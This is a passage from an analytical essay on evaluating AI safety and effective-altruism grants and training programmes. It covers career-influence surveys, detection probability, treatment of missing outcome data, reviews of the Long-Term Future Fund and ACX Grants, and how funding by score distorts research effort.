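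Among the 34 items, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, written works 20–30%, and discussion groups 10–20%. On the open question, where respondents could also name individuals they had dealt with directly, organisations received about 40%, those individuals 30%, written works 15% and groups 10%. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose lists the items that did well on every measure, including 80,000 Hours, local and university groups in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources), and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. The best-scoring item received only about 40 times as many points as the worst, whereas Rose had thought it plausible that a few efforts would prove more than 100 times as influential as the rest.

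Some of the rankings depended heavily on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to name influences themselves. Local groups came fourth or seventh on the prompted questions, but first or joint first on the open ones. Seeing a name may remind people of help they had forgotten, but it may also lead them to answer an easier question, such as whether they like the organisation. Open Philanthropy's score is also less reliable because respondents knew that a major funder would read their answers, and some may have credited it for grants to other organisations on the list.

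Famous sources also gain from the way evaluators group answers. If 20 people each name a different teacher, no teacher appears in the top ten, even if teachers together mattered as much as an author whom 20 people named. About 62% of the answers to the open question fell outside the categories of named people, organisations, works and groups. They included supportive families, an open-minded temperament and "the EA community". Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which reached a much larger and broader group, let people choose "personal contacts" as a single answer, and 38.7% did, more than chose any organisation or book.

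The survey had a high response rate, but Rose acknowledges a more basic limitation, which is that nearly everyone in it was a success story. It left out people who came across the same ideas and turned away, as well as people who never came across them. The survey was also poor at detecting recent influences. Respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015 on average, and they often took two to four years to become prominent enough for an adviser to recommend them. A programme that began in 2019 could therefore have been excellent and still scored close to zero.

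Open Philanthropy found that groups at four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received 40–55% of the points for all local groups. Those groups were older than most. Some of the credit was circular, because a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Running a group may well have deepened their commitment, but people who start groups are usually committed already. The points measure how much respondents felt an influence had helped, without subtracting what another group, book or friend would have done in its place.

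### Training programmes

Training programmes should be easier to evaluate than books because they have lists of everyone who took part and, usually, everyone who applied. Few have published evaluations that use these lists. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) checked 17 AI safety programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any similar group. Two had published the response rate of the survey behind their claims. Every programme that addressed the counterfactual did so by asking participants.

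MATS, the fellowship mentioned earlier, shares more information than most programmes. In its 2024 alumni survey, which had a 46% response rate, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. If the question applied equally to all alumni, the share for the whole group could be as low as 36% (0.46 × 0.78) if every non-respondent would have disagreed, or as high as 90% (0.36 + 0.54) if every one would have agreed. Pooling "possibly" with "probably" makes the figure even harder to interpret. About 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters takes this to suggest that many were determined enough to enter the field anyway, so the results may partly reflect MATS's skill in choosing people.

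A newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS gives no response rate and advises readers to treat the results as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to answer. All six respondents from cohort 5.0 had published since the programme, compared with 33% of the 18 from the much more recent cohort 8.1. Part of that gap is presumably because the earlier cohort had more time to publish. The employment figures are difficult to use because the table gives the share of each cohort working at an AI safety organisation as between 83% and 100%, while the accompanying text gives it as 50–80% or more.

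The same survey asked how MATS had helped. The most common answer was better research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30 and professional connections with 24. MATS concluded that networks and credentials mattered more than skills, which is true only if their mentions are added together. The distinction matters for counterfactual impact because a new skill can make someone better at a job, while a stronger CV may mainly help them get it ahead of another applicant.

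Some evaluations stop much earlier. ARENA, a course that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety, judged its May–June 2026 round against its own four goals, including speeding up participants' move into the field. Its 26 participants rated their enjoyment at 8.8 out of 10, which is useful for improving the course but is weak evidence about their careers. AI Safety Camp, a cheaper programme, commissioned an outside assessment from Holton and Yagudin of the research firm Arb. They warned that the camp attracts people already interested in the field, who might have entered it anyway. They also disclosed that Arb's directors were alumni of the camp.

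The counterfactual impact of a job placement depends on both whether the participant would have found a similar job alone and whether the employer would have found someone equally good. Suppose a programme places 100 people, 40 of whom would have found similar jobs without it. If employers could have filled half of the remaining 60 posts with equally good candidates, the programme added 30 people's worth of work to the field, although it can truthfully advertise 100 placements. Among 17 programmes, Thomas-Walters found none that had published evidence on the employers' side. The calculation leaves out some real benefits, such as getting people into jobs sooner, saving employers the cost of a search, or bringing together people who later start an organisation.

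To measure a programme's effect on its participants, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. Selection scores are noisy, so the two groups should be similar, and an evaluator could check public records 18 months later to see who works in AI safety. Several programmes take only 12 to 60 participants per round, so the evaluator would probably need to pool data from many rounds. The comparison would also estimate the effect only on marginal applicants. Commenters from the field replied that a few exceptional participants may account for most of a programme's value. Thomas-Walters answered that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, and the comparison would not resolve the disagreement.

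Ryan Kidd of MATS said that the programme's main aim is to get strong people into AI safety faster, and that Coefficient Giving has evaluated it in detail without publishing the results. Funders may therefore know more than the public record shows, but outsiders can't check the evaluation and new donors can't use it.

A placement can pass every counterfactual test and still fail to influence a decision. An adviser to large donors recalls an organisation that reported a success: someone it had placed in the US government had drafted a memo advising on an AI safety decision, and the memo had reached the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy. About a week before the organisation reported this, the administration had ignored the memo and done the exact opposite. The memo seems to have had no effect on that decision. Its arguments could still influence a later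 one in the way Weiss described, but the organisation would need other evidence to claim that.

### Norms

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave. It spreads as organisations copy a practice or come to expect criticism if they don't. Norms often leave little written record, but one in AI safety is unusually well documented: the norm that AI companies should have a frontier safety policy. Such a policy sets out how a company will test its most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them.

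METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how these policies spread. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, writes that it introduced the concept in 2023 and that the first company piloted a policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not.

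The twelve policies differed in content. All of them described safeguards for releasing models, but only nine set capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections. Eight gave conditions under which the company would halt development of a model, while those of Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI did not. An evaluator who only counted policies would find a norm shared by twelve companies and miss that only eight had promised to stop developing a dangerous model.

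These documents are good evidence of dates and wording but much weaker evidence of causes. METR's claim to have introduced the idea fits the dates, but METR is describing its own achievement, and proposing an idea is different from causing twelve companies to adopt it. The first company's staff had to accept the proposal and persuade their colleagues. Later companies may have followed METR, a competitor, or the governments that secured the Seoul promises, and any of these could have produced the shared vocabulary. Some companies might have written similar policies anyway, as their models became more dangerous and customers and officials asked harder questions.

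The norm became easier to trace once governments acted. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define tiers of risk. A company's policy could then reflect legal pressure as well as a voluntary norm. Someone tracing the Californian requirement back would quickly find the bill and its drafters, but could more easily overlook the two years of voluntary practice that gave the drafters a model.

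Companies can also abandon a norm after adopting it. When METR made its count in December 2025, Anthropic's policy was among the eight with conditions for halting development. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. An evaluator who had scored the norm two months earlier would have credited its originators with those commitments. Short observation windows usually lead evaluators to underestimate diffuse effects, but here a short window would have made the effect look more durable than it was.

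An evaluator also can't tell from the policies whether the norm changed anyone's behaviour. She would need a case in which a company delayed a model or changed its plans, to its own disadvantage, because of what it had promised. She would have to learn about it from internal records or from the people who made the decision.

### Testing a causal story

Process tracing is a method for testing explanations of a single case. The evaluator sets out the proposed chain of events and at least one rival explanation, then asks how likely each piece of evidence would be under each of them. Political scientists use the term "hoop test" for a check on evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. If METR's proposal led to the first company's policy, for example, somebody there must have known about the proposal before the company settled on its approach. Failing a hoop test rules an explanation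 out, but passing it proves little. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be hard to explain any other way, such as an early internal draft that borrowed METR's wording. Suppose the evaluator initially gives the explanation a 50% chance of being right, and expects to find such a draft 40% of the time if it is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. Finding the draft raises the probability to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.025) = 89%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 39%. Process tracing can thus provide strong evidence that a piece of work played a part in an outcome. But the probabilities are themselves judgements, and the method can't easily show how large the part was or whether someone else would soon have made the same proposal.

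Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed around 2000, suits programmes with a long chain of steps between activity and result. The evaluator first writes down how the programme is supposed to work. For example, a course might teach skills that help a participant get a job, where she does research that a company later uses. The evaluator then gathers evidence for each link, considers what else could explain the result, and looks for more evidence where the account is weakest. If the evidence supports each link and other explanations can't account for the result alone, the evaluator can reasonably conclude that the programme contributed. The method doesn't quantify the contribution, divide credit or estimate what would have happened otherwise. It is also open to abuse, because an organisation that chooses the links and witnesses itself can write a persuasive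 story about almost any success.

Comparing many cases gives some protection against persuasive stories. The Canadian agency behind the Ukrainian research examined 25 of its projects using the same questions, and Dale reports that Weiss knew of no other study comparing so many projects in so many places. A participant in the discussions suggested five conditions for influencing policy, including a clear intention to do so from the start. The agency could then check whether those conditions were more common in the successful projects. Weiss cautioned that it was hard to generalise from mining in Peru to fisheries in Asia.

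Both methods rely heavily on interviews, so they have the same memory problems that Weiss and Open Philanthropy encountered. In ten years, people asked where safety policies came from will probably name METR and Anthropic, whose names are on the early documents. They may have forgotten, or never known about, a colleague who argued in a meeting for a halting clause. Evaluators can reduce this error by asking open questions before they mention any names, interviewing people soon after the event, and checking their accounts against dated drafts and emails, although for most changes in ideas and norms nobody kept the drafts.

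## How missing information becomes a low score

An evaluator who searches for the effects of a grant and finds none can enter a zero, leave the grant out of her totals, or estimate its value from what she knows about similar grants. If she enters a zero, she is claiming that the work had no effect, when she knows only that she didn't find one. A zero may seem cautious because it gives nobody credit without evidence.

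### Detection probability

Detection probability, p, is the chance that an evaluator finds a real effect, given the method and effort she uses. Let V be the true value of a piece of work, and suppose she records V when she finds the effect and zero when she doesn't. Over many pieces of work of the same kind, her average score will be

p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = pV.

Suppose some policy projects each had a traceable effect worth 1 unit. The evaluator finds such effects 80% of the time and scores the ones she misses as zero, so the projects' average score is 0.8. Some mentoring projects each had a diffuse effect worth 2 units, but she finds these only 20% of the time, so their average score is 0.4, half that of the policy projects, even though they did twice as much good.

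These numbers are invented, but they show when a ranking will reverse. The policy projects were half as valuable as the mentoring, but being four times as easy to detect more than made up for that. If p had been 0.2 for both, every score would have been far too low, but the mentoring would still have ranked higher. A funder who only wants to rank projects can therefore tolerate a low detection probability, as long as it is about equally low for all of them.

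Ecologists have the same problem when they survey for animals, because a bird can be present without anyone seeing it. *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous* (Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues, 2014) points out that ecologists who treat every site without a sighting as empty are estimating the probability that a species is present multiplied by the probability of detecting it. In one of the paper's simulations, a species lived at 40% of sites, and a single visit had a 42–64% chance of finding it where it was present. In another, it lived at 80% of sites, but a visit had only a 14–27% chance. Using the middle of each range, two visits per site would find the species at about 30% of sites in both cases, so someone who knew only that figure could not tell whether the species lived at 40% of sites or 80%.

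Ecologists can separate how often a species is present from how often surveys detect it by visiting the same sites repeatedly. When they see a species at a site on some visits but not others, they can estimate how often a visit misses it. The corrected estimates are less precise, and with few sites the uncorrected figure can have a smaller average error. But the data don't show whether that is true of a given survey.

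The review *Accounting for Imperfect Detection in Ecology* found that, among papers that estimated the probability of detection, the median figures for a single survey ran from 0.29 at the lowest to 0.71 at the highest, and 70% of the papers had at least one estimate below 0.5. Researchers are more likely to measure detection when they suspect it is low, so the typical survey may do better. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for evaluations of AI safety work, but a funder could estimate p by auditing a random sample of its grants in much greater depth.

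### What an unsuccessful search shows

The product pV describes an average over many projects. For a single project, the evaluator needs to know how likely it is to have had an effect even though she found none. Let q be the prior chance of an effect, meaning the probability she would have given before searching. She can come away with nothing either because the work had an effect that she missed, which has probability q(1 − p), or because it had no effect, which has probability 1 − q. If she never mistakes a failure for a success, the chance that the work had an effect is

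q(1 − p) ÷ [q(1 − p) + 1 − q].

With q = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the formula gives 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 17%. With p = 0.2, it gives 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 44%. Finding nothing is good evidence of failure after a thorough search, but hardly changes the estimate after a weak one. If she never searched, or her email went to a spam folder, p is zero and the estimate stays at q.

When a score is missing, the evaluator should therefore move the estimate back towards the prior, and further when the search was weaker. In the earlier example, suppose each project had a 50% chance of working and the evaluator found nothing for either kind. A mentoring project would have an expected value of 2 × 0.44 = 0.89 units, and a policy project 1 × 0.17 = 0.17, so entering zero for both would hide a fivefold difference.

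Returning to the prior can still leave a grant with a low estimate. If only one in ten similar grants has an effect, a weak search that finds nothing lowers the chance that this one did from 10% to 8%. Repeated failed searches lower the estimate further. Five independent searches that find nothing, each with a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, would reduce a 50% prior to 25%, though five searches of the same forum are not independent.

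A grantee could exploit the formula by persuading the evaluator that the effects of its work are almost impossible to detect, because finding nothing would then barely lower its score. The evaluator can guard against this by estimating p before she searches, and by asking what she would expect to find if the work had succeeded.

### Does silence mean failure?

So far p has been the same for large and small successes, and for people who do and don't want to be found. In practice, grantees with good news may be keener to reply, in which case silence is evidence of failure. Medical researchers have studied this question in trials of programmes to help people stop smoking, where many participants never answer the follow-up. *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data* estimates that about 80% of reports on such trials count these people as still smoking. Defenders of the practice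 argue that people who quit are usually eager to report it, while people who fail are embarrassed.

*Interpreting the Outcomes of Automated Internet-Based Randomized Trials* (Leykin, Aguilera and colleagues, 2012) shows how the convention lowers the reported quit rate of a programme whose true rate is 20%. Researchers will report 20% if they reach every participant, 14% if they reach 70% of them, and 8% if they reach 40%. The reported rate has the same form as pV, with the follow-up rate in place of the probability of detection.

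One trial enrolled 16,430 smokers from 165 countries in an online programme and followed them up with automated emails. After a year, 41% of those who gave their smoking status said they had not smoked for a week. Counting everyone else as a smoker reduced the figure to 8%. In an earlier trial of the same programme with 1,000 people, staff also phoned or emailed those who didn't respond, and reached 68% of participants. About 20% of all participants in that trial had quit, even with everyone still missing counted as a smoker. That is around 30% of the people reached, well below the 41% among those who answered an automated email in the larger trial. People who replied without being chased had probably done better than average, but many of those who didn't reply had also quit.

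In *An exploration of the missing data mechanism*, Jackson, Mason and colleagues (2012) reached a similar conclusion from another internet trial. Its staff phoned each participant up to ten times and still didn't learn whether 1,036 of the 1,758 had quit. Of those who answered, 22% had. The researchers used the number of attempts each answer took to model how quitting affected people's willingness to respond, and estimated that 14–19% of those who didn't answer had quit too. That would make the overall rate about 17–20%, compared with 9% if everyone who didn't answer were counted as not having quit.

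The evidence that quitters were more willing to respond was weak, and the estimate depends on the model. Unlike smokers, grantees have a professional reason to advertise success, which makes their silence more worrying, but some work on things they can't discuss. The trials do show that a plausible explanation for why failures stay silent can justify a modest deduction and still be a very bad reason to score a missing response as zero.

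### Twenty-three grants, six blanks

Sempere's 2021 review of the Long-Term Future Fund shows how much missing information matters in a real evaluation. He examined grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so the grantees had had at least two years to produce something an outsider could see. He worked mostly alone and from public sources, partly to find out how much anyone could learn that way. He set aside five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and graded the rest against expectations.

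| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 14% |
| Too little information to grade | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | | $803,650 | |

The share of grants that did at least as well as expected depends on how the reader treats the last category.

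| Treatment of the six blanks | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| All six failed | 48% | 41% |
| Leave them out | 65% | 63% |
| All six succeeded | 74% | 76% |

The same review could thus support the claim that most of the fund's money went to grants that disappointed or that three-quarters of it went to grants that did well. The range is wider for money because the blanks were larger grants, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000 for the others. Leaving the blanks out assumes that they succeeded as often as the rest, which is reasonable when nothing else is known about them. The earlier formula would be too harsh here because it assumes that failed work always leaves a blank, whereas Sempere found enough about six disappointing grants to grade them.

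Sempere described the result as a success rate of 30 to 40%. He found this intuitively disappointing but added that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. He doesn't explain the range. Of the 17 grants he could grade, 6 (35%) beat expectations, but 11 at least met them. Someone who read only his summary could easily form a lower opinion of the fund than his table supports.

In his follow-up, he found work that his first searches had missed, which shows that p was well below 1 for a quick search. This isn't enough to estimate p, because he doesn't report how many grants he checked or how many had produced any work.

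Sempere's review of a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin shows how one message can supply missing information. Matyuhin ran Kocherga, a community hub in Moscow for people interested in effective altruism and in reasoning better. Sempere had difficulty evaluating the project because he didn't know Russian, so he wrote to Matyuhin. Matyuhin replied that the grant had kept Kocherga running until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved online, with 8–12 events and 100–120 registrations a week. Sempere graded the grant "as successful as expected". Without a reply, he might well have had too little information to grade it, even though the project would have achieved just as much. However, the information came from the person with the most interest in a good grade, and it covered attendance rather than what the events had changed.

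He also observed that grantees who had already done similar work did significantly better. Their experience may have helped, as one would expect, but experienced people probably also have websites, publications and colleagues who mention them online, so an evaluator using a search engine would find more of their successes. The review can't separate the two explanations.

### Finding the output without finding the effect

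An evaluator can also find what a project produced but miss its effect, as Sempere did when he graded the grant for Robert Miles's videos by their views. Having a view count makes it easy to overlook the lack of more important information about how the videos affected people.

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) tried to improve on view counts. They multiplied the minutes people spent watching each channel by ratings of the audience's importance, how well the videos conveyed their message, and how much the evaluator agreed with it, then divided by cost. Abramovitch also asked about 50 people which makers of AI safety videos they watched. All of them named Miles first, which surprised him given Miles's view counts, and three told him they worked in AI safety because of the videos.

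These conversations led him to rate Miles's audience at 12, compared with 4 for Rational Animations, the most viewed channel in the ranking. Miles's threefold advantage thus came from information that view counts did not contain. Another video maker in the ranking objected that people thought of Miles first mainly because he had been first in the field. A reply called *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewing time is the wrong proxy if the aim is to get people to act. The three careers are at least the kind of effect Sempere considered decisive, though nobody knows how many others there are or whether these three people would have entered the field anyway.

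### Seventy-three grants and an attempt to add them up

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs a small grants programme for projects in fields including animal welfare, drug development and AI safety. His *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) covers 73 grants, 40 from late 2021 and 33 from early 2024. Alexander asked the grantees how they were doing, which should reveal more than a web search would. He reports receiving no new update on 17 of the 73. Some people told him that his request had gone to their spam folder.

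Replies were scarcer for older grants, with updates missing for 13 of the 40 grants from the first round (33%) and 4 of the 33 from the second (12%). Diffuse effects take years to appear, so grantees may be hardest to reach when they have the most to report.

The silent grantees had mixed results. Alexander could find no trace of a planned guide to achieving political change, and a project to make open-source vaccines seemed to have mostly fizzled out. But a man who had received money to start in AI safety research now ran the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. The Good Science Project, which campaigns for better federal funding of science, also sent nothing, yet Alexander counted it among the advocacy groups that had impressed him most. He knew about it because it publishes a newsletter. An equally influential grantee that sent nothing and had no newsletter would have looked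 at least as unsuccessful as the vaccine project.

Other grantees replied but wanted their progress kept private. A group setting up a biosecurity centre at Stanford thought its work had gone well and gave no public details. A politician's career was going well, but he considered it unwise to say more. A team lobbying for a pandemic response unit at the US drug regulator asked Alexander not to discuss its progress, though he hinted that the team was struggling. Confidentiality is more common in some fields than others, so it can lower p for politics and biosecurity while leaving p high for a software project. Readers of a public review will know less than the funder who wrote it. EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, says its successor will leave some sensitive grants out of its public database and include them only in aggregate reports.

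Several grantees moved into AI safety from other work. One team received a grant for software to check the design of drug trials, then switched to AI safety research after GPT-4 was released in 2023. Some of its members later joined Anthropic. Another grantee, a political candidate, joined an AI policy think tank after losing an election. An evaluator who compares results with the original plan would mark both grants as failures, while one who looks at where the people ended up might call them successes. Neither answer establishes counterfactual impact. The drug-trial team changed course because of GPT-4, and the grant may have done little more than keep the team together until then. Alexander writes that he almost always approves of such moves but still wonders what the original project might have achieved.

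For Astral Codex Ten's one-year update in 2022, Alexander asked grantees to rate their own progress out of 10, where 5 meant "about as well as expected". The drug-trial team gave itself a 10, and the average was 6.5. Alexander suggested that applicants had underestimated their chances, were now inflating their progress, or had really done better than expected, perhaps because a large new funder had since given several of them more money. Seven projects had a question mark instead of a public rating. Alexander wasn't sure he had learned anything from the exercise, since most projects had nothing decisive to report after a year.

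Even after three years, Alexander sometimes couldn't tell whether a grant had succeeded. One grant paid for a survey of public attitudes to human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The survey, published in a scientific journal, found broad support. Alexander liked the paper and knew exactly what the grant had produced, but he couldn't tell whether it would change anyone's mind or make such trials more likely. Another grant backed a ballot proposal for a new voting system in Seattle. The city council put a rival system on the ballot, three councillors said they hoped both would fail, and voters narrowly chose the rival. Alexander asked whether this was a success, and later included it in his list of grantees' accomplishments. The formula for an unsuccessful search doesn't cover cases like this, where an evaluator may credit a grant with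 an effect that its backers never intended and that may not be good.

The programme had cost about $3 million, and Alexander tried to estimate what it had been worth. He started with the companies that had come out of it, which he valued at about $50 million together. An investor who had funded them that early might own a 5% stake, worth $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be companies, so if the other four-fifths had done equally well, they would be worth another $10 million. He called this a sanity check and didn't treat it as a real number.

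The calculation depends on an assumption that nobody can test, because the charitable projects have no market price, unlike the companies. Alexander used the grants he could value to form a prior for the ones he couldn't, instead of entering zeros. An evaluator should handle missing scores this way if the two groups are similar, but here they probably aren't very similar. Alexander noted that the estimate might be too low because the charities had not been trying to achieve a high market value, or too high because much of the companies' value came from one outlier.

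Alexander's more direct assessment also credited effects that were hard to measure. He thought that Good Ancestors, a group that lobbies the Australian government on AI safety, had repaid a substantial part of the cost of the entire programme. He estimated that it had moved the government's attention to catastrophic AI risk from a 50th-percentile outcome to a 60th-percentile one. He was less sure about the science grants, though many had led to published papers. So a diffuse effect doesn't always receive a low score, even from an evaluator with few measurements. Alexander worried that he might have overrated the lobbying, since lobbyists are good at sounding successful and politicians are good at making people feel heard.

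### When a few successes hold most of the value

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very large values make up much of the total. Many funders of early-stage work expect the value of their grants to be distributed this way. EA Funds, for example, expects most grants from its new fund to achieve little or nothing and an occasional great success to make up for the rest.

Alexander's estimate depends heavily on one such success. Manifold, a prediction market that began with $20,000 from his programme, accounted for $22 million of the $50 million. Without it, the same method would value the charitable grants at $5.6 million instead of $10 million. Manifold's valuation was also old, and the company had since struggled to find revenue.

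Small samples make this problem worse. Suppose one grant in a hundred is worth 500 units and the others are worth 1 each, so the true average is about 6. A review of 23 grants has a 79% chance (0.99²³) of including no 500-unit grant, in which case its average will be 1. If it includes exactly one, its average will be almost 23. No review of that size can produce an average close to 6, even if the evaluator finds every effect and measures it perfectly. With 73 grants, the chance of including no 500-unit grant is still 48%.

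Missing information does more damage when outcomes are heavy-tailed. The six grants with missing information in Sempere's review could change the share of successful grants by only 26 percentage points, but one of them could in principle be worth more than the other 22 grants together. His categories wouldn't have revealed this even with complete information, because a grant that slightly beat expectations and one that beat them a thousandfold would both count as "more successful than expected". The share of successful grants is therefore a poor measure of a portfolio's value if outcomes are heavy-tailed.

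Great successes are often easy to see. Nobody sent Alexander an update about Valuebase, a land valuation company that grew out of one of his grants, but it had raised $14 million and he found it easily. This should reassure an evaluator whose grantees start companies. It is much less reassuring if the greatest success was a conversation that led someone to found an important organisation five years later, because the evaluator would see the organisation without seeing the conversation that led to it.

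It is uncertain how heavy the tail of the impact distribution is in AI safety. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 career survey could give an item at most 10 points, which would have compressed any enormous influence. The 40-fold gap between the best and worst items is therefore only weak evidence that the tail is fairly moderate.

Both reviews are also dated evidence about today's grantmakers. Sempere covered 23 of the more than 820 grants the Long-Term Future Fund made from 2017 onwards, and about 2% of its spending of just under $35 million. Commenters warned him in 2021 that the fund had changed since 2018, and its managers closed it in 2026. *Closing the LTFF* explains that they didn't pass the name on because the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. Alexander's grants mostly went to other fields, and his results reflect the choices of one small programme.

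Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that its researchers can't use their evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund to decide whether to rely on its successor, because the successor has a new team and a somewhat different scope. They plan to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, when it should have made enough grants to examine. Few of those grants will have had time to produce a diffuse effect by then.

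## How funding by score changes what people work on

A biased score does little harm until someone acts on it. Once funders use scores to choose grants, applicants can see that work with traceable effects attracts money, and some will do more of it. The next evaluation then covers more of this work, so the average score rises. A funder that looks only at the scores may conclude that its grantmaking has improved and rely on them even more.

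The average score of funded work can rise through selection, when funders support different people, or through adaptation, when the same people change their work. A funder can't tell which has happened from the average, but the losses differ. After selection, the people who do diffuse work are still available, at least for a while, and another funder could support them, whereas after adaptation they are busy with something else.

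### Dividing ten units of effort

A simple example shows how much adaptation could cost. A researcher has 10 units of effort. She spends x units on work with traceable effects and the other 10 − x on work with diffuse effects, and the true value of her work is

V = 2√x + 3√(10 − x).

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort on one kind of work achieves less than the unit before. The evaluator detects 80% of the traceable value and 20% of the diffuse value, so the score is

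S = 0.8 × 2√x + 0.2 × 3√(10 − x) = 1.6√x + 0.6√(10 − x).

The researcher maximises either quantity by shifting effort until one more unit would add the same amount in both places. For true value, the condition is 1/√x = 1.5/√(10 − x), which gives x = 3.1. For the score, it is 0.8/√x = 0.3/√(10 − x), which gives x = 8.8.

| Traceable effort | Diffuse effort | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
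| 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| 3.1 (highest value) | 6.9 | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| 8.8 (highest score) | 1.2 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.3 | 5.1 |

If the researcher switches from maximising value to maximising the score, her score rises by 23% while the value of her work falls by 19%. She would do slightly more good by ignoring traceable work altogether than by maximising the score.

Selection alone can produce the same pattern, even if nobody changes what they work on. Suppose a fund can support 50 of its 100 applicants, and half of the applicants spend 3.1 units on traceable work while the other half spend 8.8. If the fund chose at random, its grantees would have an average value of 10.3 and an average score of 4.9. If it chose by score, it would pick everyone who spends 8.8, and the average score would be 10% higher and the average value 10% lower.

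The numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend on diffuse work being more productive. If the 2 and the 3 were swapped, a researcher who maximized her score would still lose 9% of the value. The size of the loss depends more on the gap in detection. With the original 2 and 3, if the evaluator detected 60% of the traceable value and 40% of the diffuse value, she would split her effort evenly and lose only 2%.

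The result also depends on her caring only about the score. A researcher who gave equal weight to the score and to true value would again split her effort evenly and lose 2%. Many people in AI safety took their jobs because they care about the outcome, so this may be more realistic, although someone whose salary depends on a grant renewal is less free to act on what she cares about.

Diminishing returns limit the damage, because the first units of diffuse work are very productive and even a researcher maximising her score does some of them. Without the square roots, she would move all her effort from diffuse to traceable work and lose a third of the value. The example fixes her total effort at 10 units. Rewards might make her work harder, but if she divided her time to maximise the score, she would need about 52% more effort to restore the original value.

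### Why a strong reward can be worse than none

Economists have a general model of this problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, so they argued that a fixed wage would be better.

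In the model, a principal (here, a funder) hires an agent (a researcher) who divides her effort between two tasks. The funder benefits from both but can measure performance on only one. It offers a fixed payment plus a reward for each unit of measured performance, and the researcher then divides her effort in the way that suits her best. The funder has to anticipate this response when it sets the reward.

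Let B₁ be the value to the funder of one more unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ the value of one more unit on the unmeasured task. Let k be the amount of effort that leaves the unmeasured task each time the researcher adds a unit to the measured one. If the funder measures the first task perfectly, the best reward per unit is

B₁ − kB₂.

If the tasks don't compete for her time, k is zero and the funder should pay the full value of the measured work. Suppose a unit of measured work is worth 2 (B₁) and a unit of the other work is worth 3 (B₂). If each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of the other, the best reward falls from 2 to 0.5. If it displaces 0.8 of a unit, the best reward is −0.4, so the funder should discourage the measured work, even though that work is valuable and the measurement is flawless. If the two tasks help each other, as they might if publishing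 papers made a researcher a better mentor, k is negative and the reward should be larger than 2.

Measurement error in a score brings the best reward for that score closer to zero, because a researcher who dislikes risk will want compensation for an income that depends partly on luck.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result concerns a builder who renovates a house. The owner can check whether he finishes on time but can't measure his attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless to her. The builder will happily work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he will divide them as the owner asks. The best contract has no bonus for speed, because even a small one would lead him to put all his effort into speed and make the job worthless.

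The result is so extreme because the builder has no preference between the tasks, so even the smallest bonus determines which one he works on. Few researchers are so indifferent. The researcher who gave equal weight to value and score lost only 2%, which suggests that a modest reward for traceable results may do little harm to people who care about their work. The fixed fee also works only if the builder will do a decent amount of work without a bonus. If he would otherwise do nothing, the owner may have to offer one and accept some distortion.

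The model does match some features of ordinary employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees typically keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants usually get no explicit reward for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses part of its long-term value, whereas a manager on commission could neglect it at the company's expense. A researcher with a short grant is more like the manager, since she is rarely paid for important work her students do ten years later.

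Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and another worker the rest, with weak rewards. Research is often hard to divide this way because the same person writes the paper and trains the student.

### Four ways a score can stop tracking value

The multitask model covers people who respond to rewards, but Goodhart's law is broader. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, only one of which requires anyone else to react.

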